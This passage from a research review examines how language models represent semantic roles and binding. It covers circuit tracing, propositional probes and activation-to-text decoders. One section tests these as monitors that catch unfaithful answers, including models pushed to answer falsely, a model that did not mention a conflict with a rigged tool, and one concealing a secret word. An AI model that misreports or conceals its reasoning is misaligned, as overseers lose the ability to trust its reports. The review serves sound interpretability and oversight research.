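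Aljaafari and colleagues reply with a paraphrase test on two roles in Pythia-1B. For location, they changed *in the* to phrases such as *near the*, and for instrument, they changed *with the* to phrases such as *using the*. They again kept only the prompts that the model completed as expected. Circuit faithfulness rose by 0.021 for instrument and fell by 0.053 for location, and the share of attribution mass in the top 20 nodes changed by less than 0.03.

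This is decent evidence that the circuits don't depend on one particular preposition. But *near the* predicts a place just as *in the* does, so the new prompts contain the same kind of clue. A better test would keep the preposition and change the role. For example, *The letter was signed by the* should be followed by an agent and *The letter was lying by the* by a location, and only the verb differs.

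The final circuits also overlap a lot, although Aljaafari and colleagues describe them as largely distinct for each role. All four attention heads in the instrument circuit also appear in the circuits for source and time, and one head in layer 12 appears in at least seven of the eight circuits. This overlap would make sense if much of each circuit handles nouns after prepositions in general.

### What the 90% is a share of

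Aljaafari and colleagues found that 20 nodes have about 90% of the attribution mass for semantic roles, but this is a share of each circuit, not of the whole model. They calculated it after discarding all but the top 200 edges. The final circuits in Pythia-1B have only 31 to 36 nodes, so 20 nodes would have 56 to 65% of the mass if it were spread evenly. The reported 89 to 92% is therefore a moderate concentration.

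Attribution mass also doesn't measure performance. The paraphrase results imply that circuit faithfulness on the original prompts was about 0.64 for instrument and 0.78 for location. The circuits therefore failed to reproduce about 36% and 22% of the full model's performance, even on prompts chosen because the model got them right.

The circuits also spread across much of the model. The simplified diagrams of the final circuits have 18 to 22 nodes, of which only two to seven are attention heads. Apart from the input and output nodes, the rest are feed-forward layers, so each circuit includes at least 12 of Pythia-1B's 16 feed-forward layers, though it leaves out most of the 128 attention heads. In the 14M model, which has just 24 heads and six feed-forward layers, 20 nodes would be about two-thirds of the network.

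### When the circuits form

Aljaafari and colleagues repeated the analysis at checkpoints over 143,000 training steps. The table shows their results for Pythia-1B. A circuit counts as stable once its top nodes stop changing much. The change-point is the bend in the one-bend line that best fits the concentration of attribution mass over training.

| Role | Indispensable from step | Stable from step | Change-point | 95% confidence interval |
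|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beneficiary | never | 50,000 | 10,000 | 128 to 10,000 |
| Instrument | 32 | 128 | 50,000 | 128 to 10,000 |
| Location | 128 | 128 | 10,000 | 128 to 10,000 |
| Time | 512 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 128 to 114,000 |
| Goal | 0 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 128 to 10,000 |
| Path | 64 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 128 to 128,000 |
| Source | 512 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 128 to 99,000 |
| Topic | 512 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 128 to 99,000 |

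The beneficiary circuit never met the threshold for being indispensable, and Aljaafari and colleagues describe it as useful but not provably necessary. Beneficiary and instrument are the only two roles they class as participants in the event.

The threshold is doubtful because the goal circuit met it at step 0, before the model had learned anything. The study also defines the threshold in several ways, one of which only requires the circuit to perform worse by itself than the full model. Meeting that version would show that the circuit is incomplete, but not that the model depends on it.

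They also conclude that circuits form well before the model depends on them. But in the table, no circuit became stable before it became indispensable, and six became stable only afterwards. The 14M model does show the claimed order, but only for three of the four roles reported.

The evidence for gradual formation is somewhat better. Measures such as the number of nodes and the density of their connections changed smoothly, and the wide intervals give no sign of a sudden transition, though noisy measurements would also produce wide intervals. The change-point of 50,000 steps for instrument lies outside its own interval of 128 to 10,000. The resampling method can produce this mismatch if the estimate is unstable, but it makes both figures unreliable for dating the change in the circuit.

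### Comparing circuits across models

The overlap between two circuits is the number of nodes or edges they share, divided by the number that appear in either.

| Models | Node overlap | Edge overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-14M and Pythia-410M | 24% | 11% |
| Pythia-14M and Pythia-1B | 29% | 12% |
| Pythia-410M and Pythia-1B | 42% | 17% |
| Pythia-1B and Llama-1B | 51% | 14% |

Aljaafari and colleagues take this to mean that models reuse similar components but connect them differently. But they identify attention heads by layer and number, and those numbers are arbitrary. There is no particular reason to expect head 2 in layer 12 of Pythia to do the same job as head 2 in layer 12 of Llama.

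Feed-forward layers could account for much of the node overlap. Pythia-1B and Llama-1B both have 16 layers. If two 30-node circuits each contained all 16 feed-forward layers and the input and output nodes, but had no attention heads in common, they would share 18 of 42 nodes, or 43%, which is not far below the observed 51%. The low edge overlap gives little reason to think the models route information about roles in the same way.

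### Moving a whole relation

Edge attribution scores each connection separately, but a relation involves several words at once. In *Relational Rank Geometry in Transformers*, Kobrosly (2026) studied how the hidden states of those words are arranged as a group, and called this arrangement a relation frame.

Kobrosly first looked for such frames in Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, using artificial prompts whose relations have three to six arguments. Three vectors in space can be left- or right-handed, and swapping two of them reverses their handedness. The sign of their determinant, a number calculated from the vectors, shows which handedness they have, and the same calculation works for larger groups. Kobrosly used entropy to measure how consistent the signs were. It is 0 bits if every group has the same sign and 1 bit if the signs are evenly split.

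Groups of words that belonged to one relation had more consistent signs than scrambled groups. The difference ranged from 0.11 to 0.95 bits and was largest when the calculation used as many dimensions as the relation had arguments. Across several prompt templates, the pattern held throughout for the largest model, but the results were mixed in places for the other two.

He then tested whether changing a frame changes the answer. Each prompt contained an eight-by-eight grid, with YES or NO marking which row goes with which column. In the "clean" version every row had its own column, while in the "corrupt" version several rows shared one, which changed the correct answer. The 8B model couldn't do the task, so Kobrosly tested the two larger ones on 32 prompts. He ran the corrupt version and altered the hidden states at the YES and NO markers in layer 5. In the table, 0 means that the model favours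 the corrupt answer as before, and 1 means that it favours the clean answer as strongly as on the clean prompt.

| Change to the hidden states | 70B | 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Clean arrangement, same average | 1.006 | 0.991 |
| Clean arrangement with its order shuffled | 0.140 | 0.093 |
| Average moved, same arrangement | 0.002 | −0.004 |
| Random noise of equal size | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Clean change applied at other words | −0.096 | −0.040 |

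The model clearly uses the information in these hidden states, and the order of that information matters. This is not very surprising, because the markers state the relation outright. Layer 5 is early in models of this size, so replacing the states there may be little different from changing YES to NO in the prompt. Moving every marker by the same amount was unlikely to work because it doesn't indicate which ones should change. Kobrosly notes that the result may not extend to other relations, because the clean grid always paired the first row with the first column, the second with the second, and so on. The experiment involves no agents or patients, and ordinary sentences don't have YES and NO markers.

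### Editing who did it

Two studies from August 2026 come closer to testing agents. In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) used Smolensky's tensor products to approximate the hidden states of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b as sums of words bound to roles. They could then subtract one binding and add another. For example, in *The economists stopped the polite tourists*, they could move *polite* to the subject, and the model then behaved as if the economists were polite instead of the tourists.

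Across 31 kinds of edit in arithmetic, logic, code and language, the model gave the intended output 90.3% of the time on average. Edits that followed the sentence's structure worked well, but those that followed only word order mostly failed. To move a word to a new role, McCoy and colleagues usually had to edit the hidden states of many words. When they replaced one word with another, editing only that word's hidden states worked almost as well. This suggests that information about structure is spread across the sentence, so it would be easy to miss when studying one hidden state at a time.

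They also found that hidden states at the final full stop mainly record word order, not grammatical structure. This is another reason to doubt that the full stop is a good place to look for semantic roles.

But the roles in these edits are grammatical positions, such as subject and object. One task was to turn active sentences into passives, and the main clause of every input was active, so its subject was also its agent. The edits therefore can't show whether the model was using the subject position or the agent role.

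Zhang and McCoy's experiment, which changed a model's answer from an actor to a linguist, has a similar weakness, although the model had to complete a passive sentence. Patching worked at the subject in early layers and at the last word of the prompt in later ones, so the information evidently moves to the last word before the model answers. But the passive sentence, *the student will be seen by the*, already names the student, so the model could succeed by choosing the only other person in the first sentence. The edit also replaced one agent with another rather than swapping the agent and the patient.

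Models' predictions offer some evidence that they distinguish semantic roles even when the grammar changes. *Do Language Models Learn Position-Role Mappings?* (2022) found that BERT distinguishes the position of a thing given from that of its recipient in both active and passive sentences. This doesn't identify the internal information behind the predictions. Researchers could test that more directly by learning how the model's internal states differ between agents and patients in active sentences, then using that difference to swap the roles inside a model that has just processed *The chef was pushed by the painter*. If the model uses semantic roles, it should now answer that the chef did the pushing. An edit that only affects subjects and objects should fail or have the wrong effect, because the chef is already the subject.

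## Can propositions read from inside a model expose an unfaithful answer?

Suppose a model is given the text *Greg is a nurse. Laura is a physicist* and then answers that Greg is a physicist. If its hidden states contain the proposition WorksAs(Greg, nurse), the model probably read the text correctly and went wrong only when it answered. A proposition is a predicate with its arguments filled in. An overseer who could decode propositions from hidden states could compare them with the model's output.

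The overseer needs to know both which words are present and which person has which job (the binding). Probes that detect only the words *Greg*, *Laura*, *nurse* and *physicist* would give the same result if the two people exchanged jobs.

### Binding IDs

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, proposed that models solve this problem by tagging words. If a text places Alice in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, Alice and France get one tag and Bob and Thailand get another. When someone asks which city Bob lives in, the model looks for the country that has Bob's tag and answers *Bangkok*. Feng and Steinhardt call the tags binding IDs. In their account, the hidden state *Z* at a word is the sum of a vector for the word and a vector for the *k*th tag:

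*Z* = *f*(word) + *b*(*k*)

This is simpler than a tensor product, which multiplies a word's vector by a role's vector.

The researchers tested the idea by patching the model's hidden states. When they replaced those at *France* with the hidden states of another country from a second text, the model linked Alice to the new country. Changing the position information so that the two countries seemed to have traded places hardly affected the answers, so the model wasn't just matching words by position.

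They then changed the tags directly. In each of 500 samples, they subtracted the first country's hidden state from the second's, then averaged the results. The countries vary from text to text, so their effects should cancel out and leave the difference between the two tags. Adding this average to the first country's hidden state and subtracting it from the second's should swap their tags. The table shows how often LLaMA-30B still gave the answer that the original text supports.

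| Change to the hidden states | Question about first person (%) | Question about second person (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99 | 100 |
| Swap the countries' tags | 0 | 3 |
| Swap the people's tags | 0 | 1 |
| Swap both | 97 | 99 |

Swapping both sets of tags restored the original pairs, and accuracy recovered, as the account predicts. Random vectors of the same size had almost no effect.

The tags also work across tasks to some extent. In texts with three people, tags taken from a task about coloured shapes gave 71% accuracy on the capitals task. The capitals task's own tags gave 88%, and guessing would give 33%. But Feng and Steinhardt found that the model used a different mechanism in a question-answering task.

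A shared tag shows that two words belong together, but not what role each one plays. The tag is enough for Alice and France, because a country can't live in a person. But in *Greg pushed Laura*, both people belong to the same event, and a shared tag wouldn't show who pushed whom.

### Building propositions

*Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (2021) read propositions from hidden states by testing candidates that the researchers had listed in advance. The propositions described facts about small artificial worlds, such as what a beaker contains. In *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024) instead decoded words separately and combined them into propositions. Their world has 60 names, 16 countries, 41 foods and 14 occupations, which allow 4,260 propositions about where people live, what they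 like to eat and what work they do. The probes need only 131 word vectors for all of these.

Feng and colleagues built a vector for each word by averaging the hidden states where it occurs and subtracting the average for all words of its kind, such as occupations. The occupation probe labels a new hidden state *nurse* if it matches the *nurse* vector better than any other occupation vector and the match exceeds a threshold. If no match exceeds the threshold, the probe returns nothing.

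To connect the words, they looked for the binding subspace, the small set of directions in which the tags differ:

1. Take a text about two people and two countries, and move both pairs' tags to their midpoint. The model can no longer tell who lives where, so the correct country gets a probability of about 0.5.
2. Shift the first person's hidden state in some direction *x* and the first country's in some direction *y*. Shift the second pair the opposite way.
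3. Measure the new probability of the correct answer, *F*(*x*, *y*). If it rises above 0.5, the two directions work together to bind a person to a country.
4. Calculate this effect for all pairs of directions at once, using the second derivatives of *F*, and keep the 50 strongest of the 5,120 directions.

Because the method tests how the model reacts to changes, it can find tags that don't occur in the original texts. In texts with three people, swapping two people's values in these 50 directions also swapped their countries in the model's answers, so the model uses this information.

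The similarity of two words is a weighted sum over the binding directions, where *aᵢ* and *bᵢ* are the words' values in direction *i* and *sᵢ* is the strength of that direction:

*d* = Σ *sᵢ*² *aᵢbᵢ*

Suppose there are only two directions, with strengths 2 and 1. Let Greg be (2, 1), Laura (−1, 2), nurse (1, 1) and physicist (−2, 1). The similarity between Greg and nurse is 4 × 2 × 1 + 1 × 1 × 1 = 9.

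| | nurse | physicist |
|---|---|---|
| Greg | 9 | −15 |
| Laura | −2 | 10 |

For each job, the probe picks the name with the highest similarity, which gives WorksAs(Greg, nurse) and WorksAs(Laura, physicist). It assigns the predicate WorksAs without decoding the verb, because *nurse* is an occupation.

### When the answers went wrong

Feng and colleagues tested the method on Tulu-2-13B, a version of Llama 2 trained to follow instructions. Each text gives six facts about two people. They trained the probes on simple template sentences, then tested them on short stories that GPT-3.5 wrote from the same facts and on Spanish translations of those stories. For comparison, they prompted the model about each fact and restricted its answers to the same lists of words.

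They also made the model answer wrongly, either by adding an instruction before the text to give opposite answers or by fine-tuning it to answer questions about Spanish texts incorrectly. The table shows how often all six facts were right and the average overlap with the true facts. Overlap is again the number of shared items divided by the number of distinct items across both sets, so five correct facts and one wrong one score 5/7, or 0.71.

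| Texts | Answers: all six right (%) | Answers: overlap | Probes: all six right (%) | Probes: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Templates | 100 | 1.00 | 97 | 0.99 |
| English stories | 93 | 0.98 | 55 | 0.90 |
| Spanish stories | 40 | 0.78 | 26 | 0.78 |
| Templates, misleading instruction | 7 | 0.49 | 98 | 0.99 |
| English stories, misleading instruction | 4 | 0.48 | 55 | 0.90 |
| Spanish stories, misleading instruction | 6 | 0.51 | 24 | 0.76 |
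| Spanish stories, fine-tuned to answer wrongly | 0 | 0.00 | 9 | 0.68 |

The misleading instruction ruined the answers but barely affected the probes. After the harmful fine-tuning, the probes still recovered many of the facts but got all six right in only 9% of the texts.

Binding was essential to these results. When Feng and colleagues replaced the binding subspace with random directions, overlap on the templates fell from 0.99 to 0.33. Someone who knew all the words but assigned every fact to the same person would also score 0.33, getting three of nine propositions right.

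Most of the errors on stories seem to come from the word probes. On English stories, the probes identified the right names in 99% of texts, countries in 92%, occupations in 88% and foods in 85%. If their errors were independent, all four would be right in about 68% of texts, so binding errors would explain only the drop from 68% to 55%. In Spanish, the food probe identified the right foods in only 58% of texts.

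The probes' error rate would cause many false alarms in a monitor that flags every text where the answers and the decoded propositions disagree. On ordinary English stories, the model's answers were all correct for 93% of the stories, and the probes' propositions were all correct for 55%. So in at least 38% of the stories, the answers were all correct but the probes contradicted or missed part of them.

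Feng and colleagues also tested gender stereotypes, using texts that state the genders of two people in different occupations. Both the answers and the probes were less accurate when the text went against the stereotype, but the probes were less affected. They conclude that bias partly changes how the model binds the words in the first place. The decoded proposition can then contain the same mistake as the answer, in which case comparing the two won't reveal it.

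### Does the model believe the propositions?

The misleading instruction is a fairly easy test. A model usually has to work out the right answer before it can give the opposite, so the correct facts are very likely still in its hidden states. But the probes can't be expected to correct a model that confuses Greg with Laura while reading.

A decoded proposition that matches the text also doesn't show that the model represents the text as true. If a story describes Einstein as a cook, a good probe should decode WorksAs(Einstein, cook), even if the model's answers would contradict it in any other context. Feng and Steinhardt use "believes" for a model's answers, but say in a footnote that this is only shorthand.

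The philosopher David Chalmers discusses the same problem in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He notes that probes mostly show what a hidden state correlates with, not how the system uses it, although interventions can help. He calls Feng and colleagues' method suggestive but "highly regimented". It requires researchers to know which propositions are true for the training texts, which is easy in an artificial world and hard elsewhere, and it doesn't obviously extend to goals or degrees of confidence. Chalmers also thinks researchers don't need to settle whether AI systems have minds before studying belief-like states that help predict behaviour.

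A more practical objection is that every proposition Feng and colleagues decoded is stated in the text, so an overseer could check the answer by giving the text to another model. Denamganaï (2026) argues in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* that a monitor with access to hidden states can outperform one that reads just the transcript, but only on claims the transcript doesn't settle. A second model might be a cheaper and more accurate way to catch a wrong answer about Greg's job. The probes would still help to show whether the first model misread the text or misreported it.

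### More people, changing facts and other models

The texts in these experiments were short and always about two people. With three people, the similarity scores did not clearly separate the second from the third. Word order also affected accuracy. When a text named Alice and Bob and then gave Bob's country before Alice's, the probes got both countries right only 44% of the time. Requiring each person to have a different country raised this to 76%.

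Later work suggests that longer texts would be harder still. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, studied how nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters retrieve bound words. In one example, the original text says that Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Tim loves. A second text has Joe with ale, Ann with pie, Pete with jam and Tim with tea, and asks about Ann. The researchers copied the hidden state at the end of the second prompt into the first. The model's new answer shows what that state contained:

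- *jam* if it pointed to the second pair in the list
- *ale* if it pointed to whatever goes with Ann
- *pie* if it pointed directly to the word *pie*

All three happened. In lists of 20 groups, position worked well at the beginning and end, but in the most closely studied model it explained only about 20% of the answers in the middle. The binding subspace partly tracks order, so a probe built from two-person texts might become unreliable where the model switches to other mechanisms.

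Facts can also change within a text. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) looked in Llama-3.1-70B for the contents of several boxes after a series of changes, and found no consistent record of the overall state at the last token. A probe that reads the word *nurse* might therefore return an outdated fact if Greg leaves nursing halfway through a story.

Models also don't necessarily all learn the same tags. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained networks from scratch and found that varied training data mattered much more than the type of network. In their main task, the model has to continue a pattern such as ABA or ABB. When each token always had the same role in training, accuracy on similar examples was near perfect, but swapping the internal representations of the roles hardly ever changed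 the answer. When tokens had no fixed role, the swap changed the answer 98% of the time. Varied data also encouraged binding IDs in a second task. A model can evidently give correct answers without the internal structure that a probe is designed to read.

### Decoding hidden states into ordinary English

The main rival method has no fixed list of words or predicates. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, a study from the AI company Anthropic, trained one language model to describe a hidden state *h* in English and another to rebuild the hidden state from the description *z*. Training reduces the average squared distance between the original and the rebuilt version:

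loss = average of |*h* − rebuilt(*z*)|²

Both models first learn from summaries that Claude, Anthropic's language model, wrote of the preceding text. After that, nobody has to label what the hidden states mean. The second model used the finished descriptions to recover 60 to 80% of the variation in the hidden states.

This method can find things that nobody thought to look for, which a probe for countries, foods and jobs cannot do. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 used a calculation tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before calling the tool and then relied on its own result. A separate method of tracing the model's computation supported this.

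Related methods extend the idea to other models. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) described the difference between a model's hidden states before and after fine-tuning. For most of the models they tested, the descriptions revealed a secret word that the fine-tuned model had learned to conceal. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) uses one decoder to describe several different models, with a small adapter for each.

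Free text often contains invented details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that a description of a text about Korean history might name a historical source that the text never mentions. They recommend trusting general themes over specific claims, and giving more weight to claims that recur at several nearby words. Invented details are a problem for questions about who did what to whom, because a description could correctly convey that a text is about two people's jobs but wrongly say that Laura is the nurse.

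The training helps to explain this. A description earns a higher reward if the second model can use it to rebuild the hidden state more accurately (*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, 2026), but the training doesn't directly reward the truth of each claim.

Denamganaï measured the consequences for one publicly released pair of models. He used the second model to judge descriptions by rebuilding a hidden state from each one and comparing it with the real state. The correct description gave a closer match than descriptions of other conversations in all 320 comparisons. It gave a closer match than a fluent version of itself with one false claim in only 60.2% of 35 comparisons, with a standard error of 6.7 points. That is about one and a half standard errors above chance, so it could easily be luck. A human overseer would probably do no better,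 since people can't see the original hidden state in a form they could compare. The study is small, and its false claims introduced content missing from the conversation instead of swapping people's roles.

Both methods allow some causal checks. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed a description of a planned rhyme from *rabbit* to *mouse*, turned both versions back into hidden states and used the difference to steer the model. The steering worked about half the time, which shows that the description captured something the model uses, but not that every sentence in the description is true.

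A decoded proposition such as WorksAs(Greg, nurse) is much easier to check than a free-text description. A reader can compare it with one sentence of the transcript, and researchers can measure beforehand how often the probe gets occupations wrong. Free text can include claims about plans or motives that nothing in the transcript confirms or rules out. An overseer most needs access to hidden states for these claims, but neither method yet offers a reliable way to verify each one.

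## Does adding role structure to a model improve its predictions or its explanations?

Researchers can give a model role labels instead of searching for roles in a model that learned from plain text. A separate program labels who did what to whom, and the model receives the labels along with the sentence. This might make the model's answers more accurate, and it might give people a truer account of how the model reached them. These two benefits need separate tests, because role labels can improve a model's answers in ways nobody understands.

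### Small gains for BERT

*Semantics-aware BERT for Language Understanding* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2019) introduced SemBERT, which joins a vector for each word's PropBank labels to BERT's vector for that word. On GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, the larger version of SemBERT averaged 82.9, compared with 80.5 for BERT. On SQuAD 2.0, which tests reading comprehension, F1 rose from 83.6 to 85.2.

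Zhang and colleagues credit the role labels with SemBERT's entire gain over BERT. But about two-thirds of the total improvement across the eight GLUE tasks they list comes from RTE, a small dataset for testing whether a model can tell if one text follows from another. SemBERT scored 84.5 on RTE and BERT scored 70.1, but for this task SemBERT had also trained on MNLI, a far larger dataset of the same kind, and BERT had not.

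Some of the benefit may also have come from phrase boundaries rather than roles. When the researchers replaced the labels with marks that showed only which words belong to a phrase, the F1 of their best SQuAD model fell from 87.93 to 87.02. When they randomly replaced 40% of the labels with wrong ones, F1 fell only to 87.24. They take the second result as a sign that SemBERT tolerates noise, but it could equally mean that SemBERT made little use of the roles.

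Questions whose answers depend on roles are a better test. *Is Semantic-aware BERT more Linguistically Aware?* (Liu, Jindal and Li, 2022) tests models on such questions from HANS, a dataset of sentence pairs that share most of their words, where the model has to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first. The paper also introduces LingBERT, a variant that keeps each verb's labels separate and adds a layer to combine them with the words. The table shows accuracy in per cent. The first two rows are for models trained on SNLI, another dataset for the same task.

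| Test | BERT | SemBERT | LingBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The student saw the managers* → *The managers saw the student* | 67.8 | 61.4 | 75.4 |
| *The lawyers were recommended by the doctor* → *The lawyers recommended the doctor* | 17.9 | 30.8 | 33.0 |
| All of HANS, after training on SNLI | 58.8 | 57.9 | 60.0 |
| All of HANS, after training on MNLI | 66.2 | 53.4 | 58.6 |

The passive row is the most informative. The role labels almost reveal the answer, because the lawyers are ARG1 in the first sentence and ARG0 in the second. Both models with role labels did better than BERT, but they still got at least two-thirds of these pairs wrong. After training on MNLI, both did worse than BERT on HANS as a whole, and SemBERT was barely better than guessing. Liu and colleagues tested whether the complexity of the training sentences or the quality of the labels was the reason, and ruled out both.

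### What RoBERTa lacked

In *Infusing Finetuning with Semantic Dependencies*, Wu, Peng and Smith first tested how well a probe could recover semantic dependencies, which are labelled links between predicates and their arguments, from RoBERTa, a successor to BERT. A linear probe on the frozen model had an F1 of 70.7, while a full parser that also fine-tuned RoBERTa reached 94.2. The gap was much smaller for grammatical links, at 81.7 against 95.2. The probe got the whole semantic graph right for only 3.1% of sentences. The simple probe couldn't extract the missing information, though RoBERTa may still have encoded it.

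Their system, SIFT, therefore adds the graph during fine-tuning. A parser finds the links, and an extra network passes information between linked words, using a different calculation for each type of link. The table shows average GLUE scores for the smaller RoBERTa model over three or four training runs per task.

| Structure added | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 86.4 |
| Grammatical links | 86.7 |
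| Semantic links without labels | 86.8 |
| Semantic links with labels (SIFT) | 87.0 |

Semantic structure helped slightly more than grammatical structure did. Most of the gain remained when the network ignored the role labels, so knowing which words belong together mattered more than knowing each word's role.

SIFT helped most when training data was scarce. With 392 training examples from MNLI, accuracy rose from 58.7 to 61.2%, but with all 392,000 it rose only from 87.7 to 87.9%. SIFT also did slightly better on questions about predicate-argument structure, but worse on questions about word meaning and general knowledge. If explicit structure mainly makes up for a lack of training, models that have learned from far more text should gain less from it.

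### Graphs and prose in prompts

The simplest way to give a large language model role structure is to put it in the prompt. Jin, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing the Role of Semantic Representations*, gave GPT-4 each text together with its AMR graph, written out in nested brackets. Scores fell on four of five tasks, by up to 3.87 points for checking interactions described in biomedical text, and rose by 0.61 points on the fifth, turning questions into database queries.

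These averages hide many changes in both directions. When GPT-4 had to decide whether two sentences were paraphrases, adding the graphs corrected its answer for 16.5% of pairs and made it wrong for 20.2%. Jin and colleagues found it hard to predict which would happen, though idioms were a clear problem. For example, the AMR graph for *Her swan song disappointed her fans* looks much more like the graph for *bird song* than the one for *final performance*.

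In 50 paraphrase problems that the researchers checked by hand, GPT-4 listed the similarities and differences between the graphs with an F1 of 97%. But its final answer agreed with its own comparison only 80% of the time.

In *SR-LLM*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) suspected that the bracket notation was the problem, so they turned the structures into sentences such as "person is the doer of the action". They tested three models on ten tasks and averaged the results across AMR, grammar trees and logical formulas. Adding the structures in their original notation lowered 28 of the 30 scores, while adding them as prose raised 22. With prose, the weakest model, Llama-3.1-8B, improved on all ten tasks, but the strongest, GPT-4o-mini, improved on only four.

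The prose version had an unfair advantage, however, because GPT-4o-mini polished its sentences with access to the original text. Llama therefore got help from a stronger model as well as from the structure. A fair comparison would also test Llama with a GPT-4o-mini paraphrase made without a graph. The models do seem to have used the content of the descriptions, because those based on faulty AMR graphs lowered Llama's paraphrase score by 9.3 points, while those based on corrected graphs raised it by 4.8.

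Adding role structure may help models more with longer texts than with short ones. Raut, Zhu and Pacheco (2025), in *Can LLMs Interpret and Leverage Structured Linguistic Representations?*, found that adding AMR graphs made Llama-3.1-8B's summaries of dialogues more similar to human ones, raising cosine similarity from 66 to 76%. Two other models showed no such gain, and Llama's gain became uncertain when the prompt included worked examples. Cosine similarity is also a poor measure of whether a summary correctly states who did what to whom. On short passages from SQuAD, the graphs lowered Llama's F1 from 59 to 52%.

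### A failed replication

SR-LLM's largest gains came from fine-tuning Llama on a mix of plain text and text with structures. In *On the (In)effectiveness of AMR Augmentation for Large Language Models* (September 2026), Nguyen, Staiano and Sullivan repeated this experiment with AMR on nine of the ten tasks. They chose the best learning rate for each condition and trained each model five times. The table shows some of the results for Llama-3.1-8B.

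| Task | SR-LLM: text only | SR-LLM: with structure | Replication: text only | Replication: with AMR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrases | 68.9 | 81.0 | 93.1 | 92.6 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 35.5 | 54.9 | 90.9 | 91.3 |
| Sentiment | 75.6 | 83.7 | 96.2 | 96.5 |
| Database queries | 41.2 | 48.9 | 57.1 | 58.3 |

The original gains appear to come from a badly trained comparison model. Its score of 35.5 in the second row is far below the roughly 91% that BERT reaches. In the replication, two of 36 comparisons were statistically significant, one in favour of AMR and one against, which is about the number expected by chance.

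Nguyen and colleagues also fine-tuned the models to turn AMR graphs back into text, in case they had been ignoring the notation, but this didn't consistently improve the results. AMR didn't help with harder tasks that involve several sentences, such as summarisation, either. The researchers conclude that the graphs give these models no information about relations that they can't already get from the text.

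### Roles in REFLECT's attention

The main recent claim of a benefit comes from *REFLECT* (Youm, Stocks Natalias and colleagues, 2026), which returns to BERT to detect sentiment, emotion, politeness and formality. It chooses the roles for each based on theories of communication. For example, it uses the predicate, ARG1 and modifiers for emotion, and the link from ARG0 to ARG2 plus modifiers for politeness.

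For sentiment and emotion, REFLECT averages BERT's hidden states over the words in each role. It then weights the roles by how relevant they are to the sentence as a whole:

*wᵣ* = softmax(*q* · *kᵣ* ÷ √*d* + log *eᵣ*)

Here *q* comes from BERT's vector for the whole sentence, *kᵣ* comes from the average for role *r*, and *d* is the length of these vectors. The softmax function turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. The value *eᵣ* is 1 if the sentence contains role *r* and 0 if it doesn't. Since the logarithm of 0 is minus infinity, a missing role gets no weight.

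For politeness and formality, REFLECT uses directional attention. For politeness in *Could you possibly send me the link?*, it attends from *you* (ARG0) only to *me* (ARG2) and the modifiers *could* and *possibly*. For formality, it attends from ARG0 to ARG1.

A gate then decides how much the resulting role vector *r* should change the sentence vector *p*:

*g* = σ(*W*[*p*; *r*] + *b*)

*h* = *p* + *g* ⊙ *r*

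The function σ keeps every number in *g* between 0 and 1, *W* and *b* are learned, and ⊙ means multiplying the lists item by item. REFLECT first adjusts *r* to the same length as *p*. The final prediction depends on *h*. If one number in *p* is 0.8, its counterpart in *r* is −0.5 and the gate is 0.2, the result is 0.8 + 0.2 × (−0.5) = 0.7. If the gate is 0, the result stays at 0.8 and the roles have no effect. A simpler variant of REFLECT has no gate and places *p* and *r* side by side.

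### How strong are REFLECT's gains?

Youm and colleagues compared four versions of REFLECT with two versions of plain BERT. The table shows the best version of each model. Macro-F1 averages the categories' F1 scores, so rare emotions count as much as common ones.

| Task | Measure | BERT | REFLECT | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion | Macro-F1 | 0.459 | 0.480 | 0.0037 |
| Formality | F1 | 0.934 | 0.948 | 0.00003 |
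| Politeness | Correlation with human ratings | 0.622 | 0.641 | not reported |
| Sentiment | Macro-F1 | 0.659 | 0.670 | 0.15 |

The abstract and conclusion describe the politeness gain as statistically reliable or significant, but the paper reports no test of it. The test used for the other tasks compares right and wrong answers, so it doesn't apply directly to politeness scores on a scale from 0 to 4.

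Comparing the best of four REFLECT versions with the best of two other models also favours REFLECT. If all six models were equally good and differed only by luck, one of REFLECT's four would come first two-thirds of the time. Each model was trained only once, with a single random seed. The reported *p*-values account for chance in the choice of test sentences, but not for luck in training or for picking the best version.

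The formality result is the most convincing, because all four versions of REFLECT beat both BERT models. The gated version with the simpler prediction layer also beat the corresponding BERT model on all four tasks. But it did badly on the second dataset, 1,924 text messages from 74 teenagers who had rated their own emotions. Its correlation with the ratings was 0.525, compared with 0.569 for the better BERT model. One version of REFLECT beat both BERT models, at 0.575, and the other three fell below both. The tiny *p*-values reported with these correlations are evidence only that the correlations differ from zero, not that REFLECT differs from BERT.

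Even a solid gain wouldn't show that the roles caused it, because REFLECT also adds new layers to BERT. REFLECT lacks a shuffled-role control, which would keep the same layers and training but assign each sentence's labels to randomly chosen phrases. If the control scored as well as the real version, the roles would not be responsible for the gain. The closest earlier test is SemBERT's, in which making 40% of the labels wrong lowered F1 by only 0.7 points.

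### Explanations that mention roles

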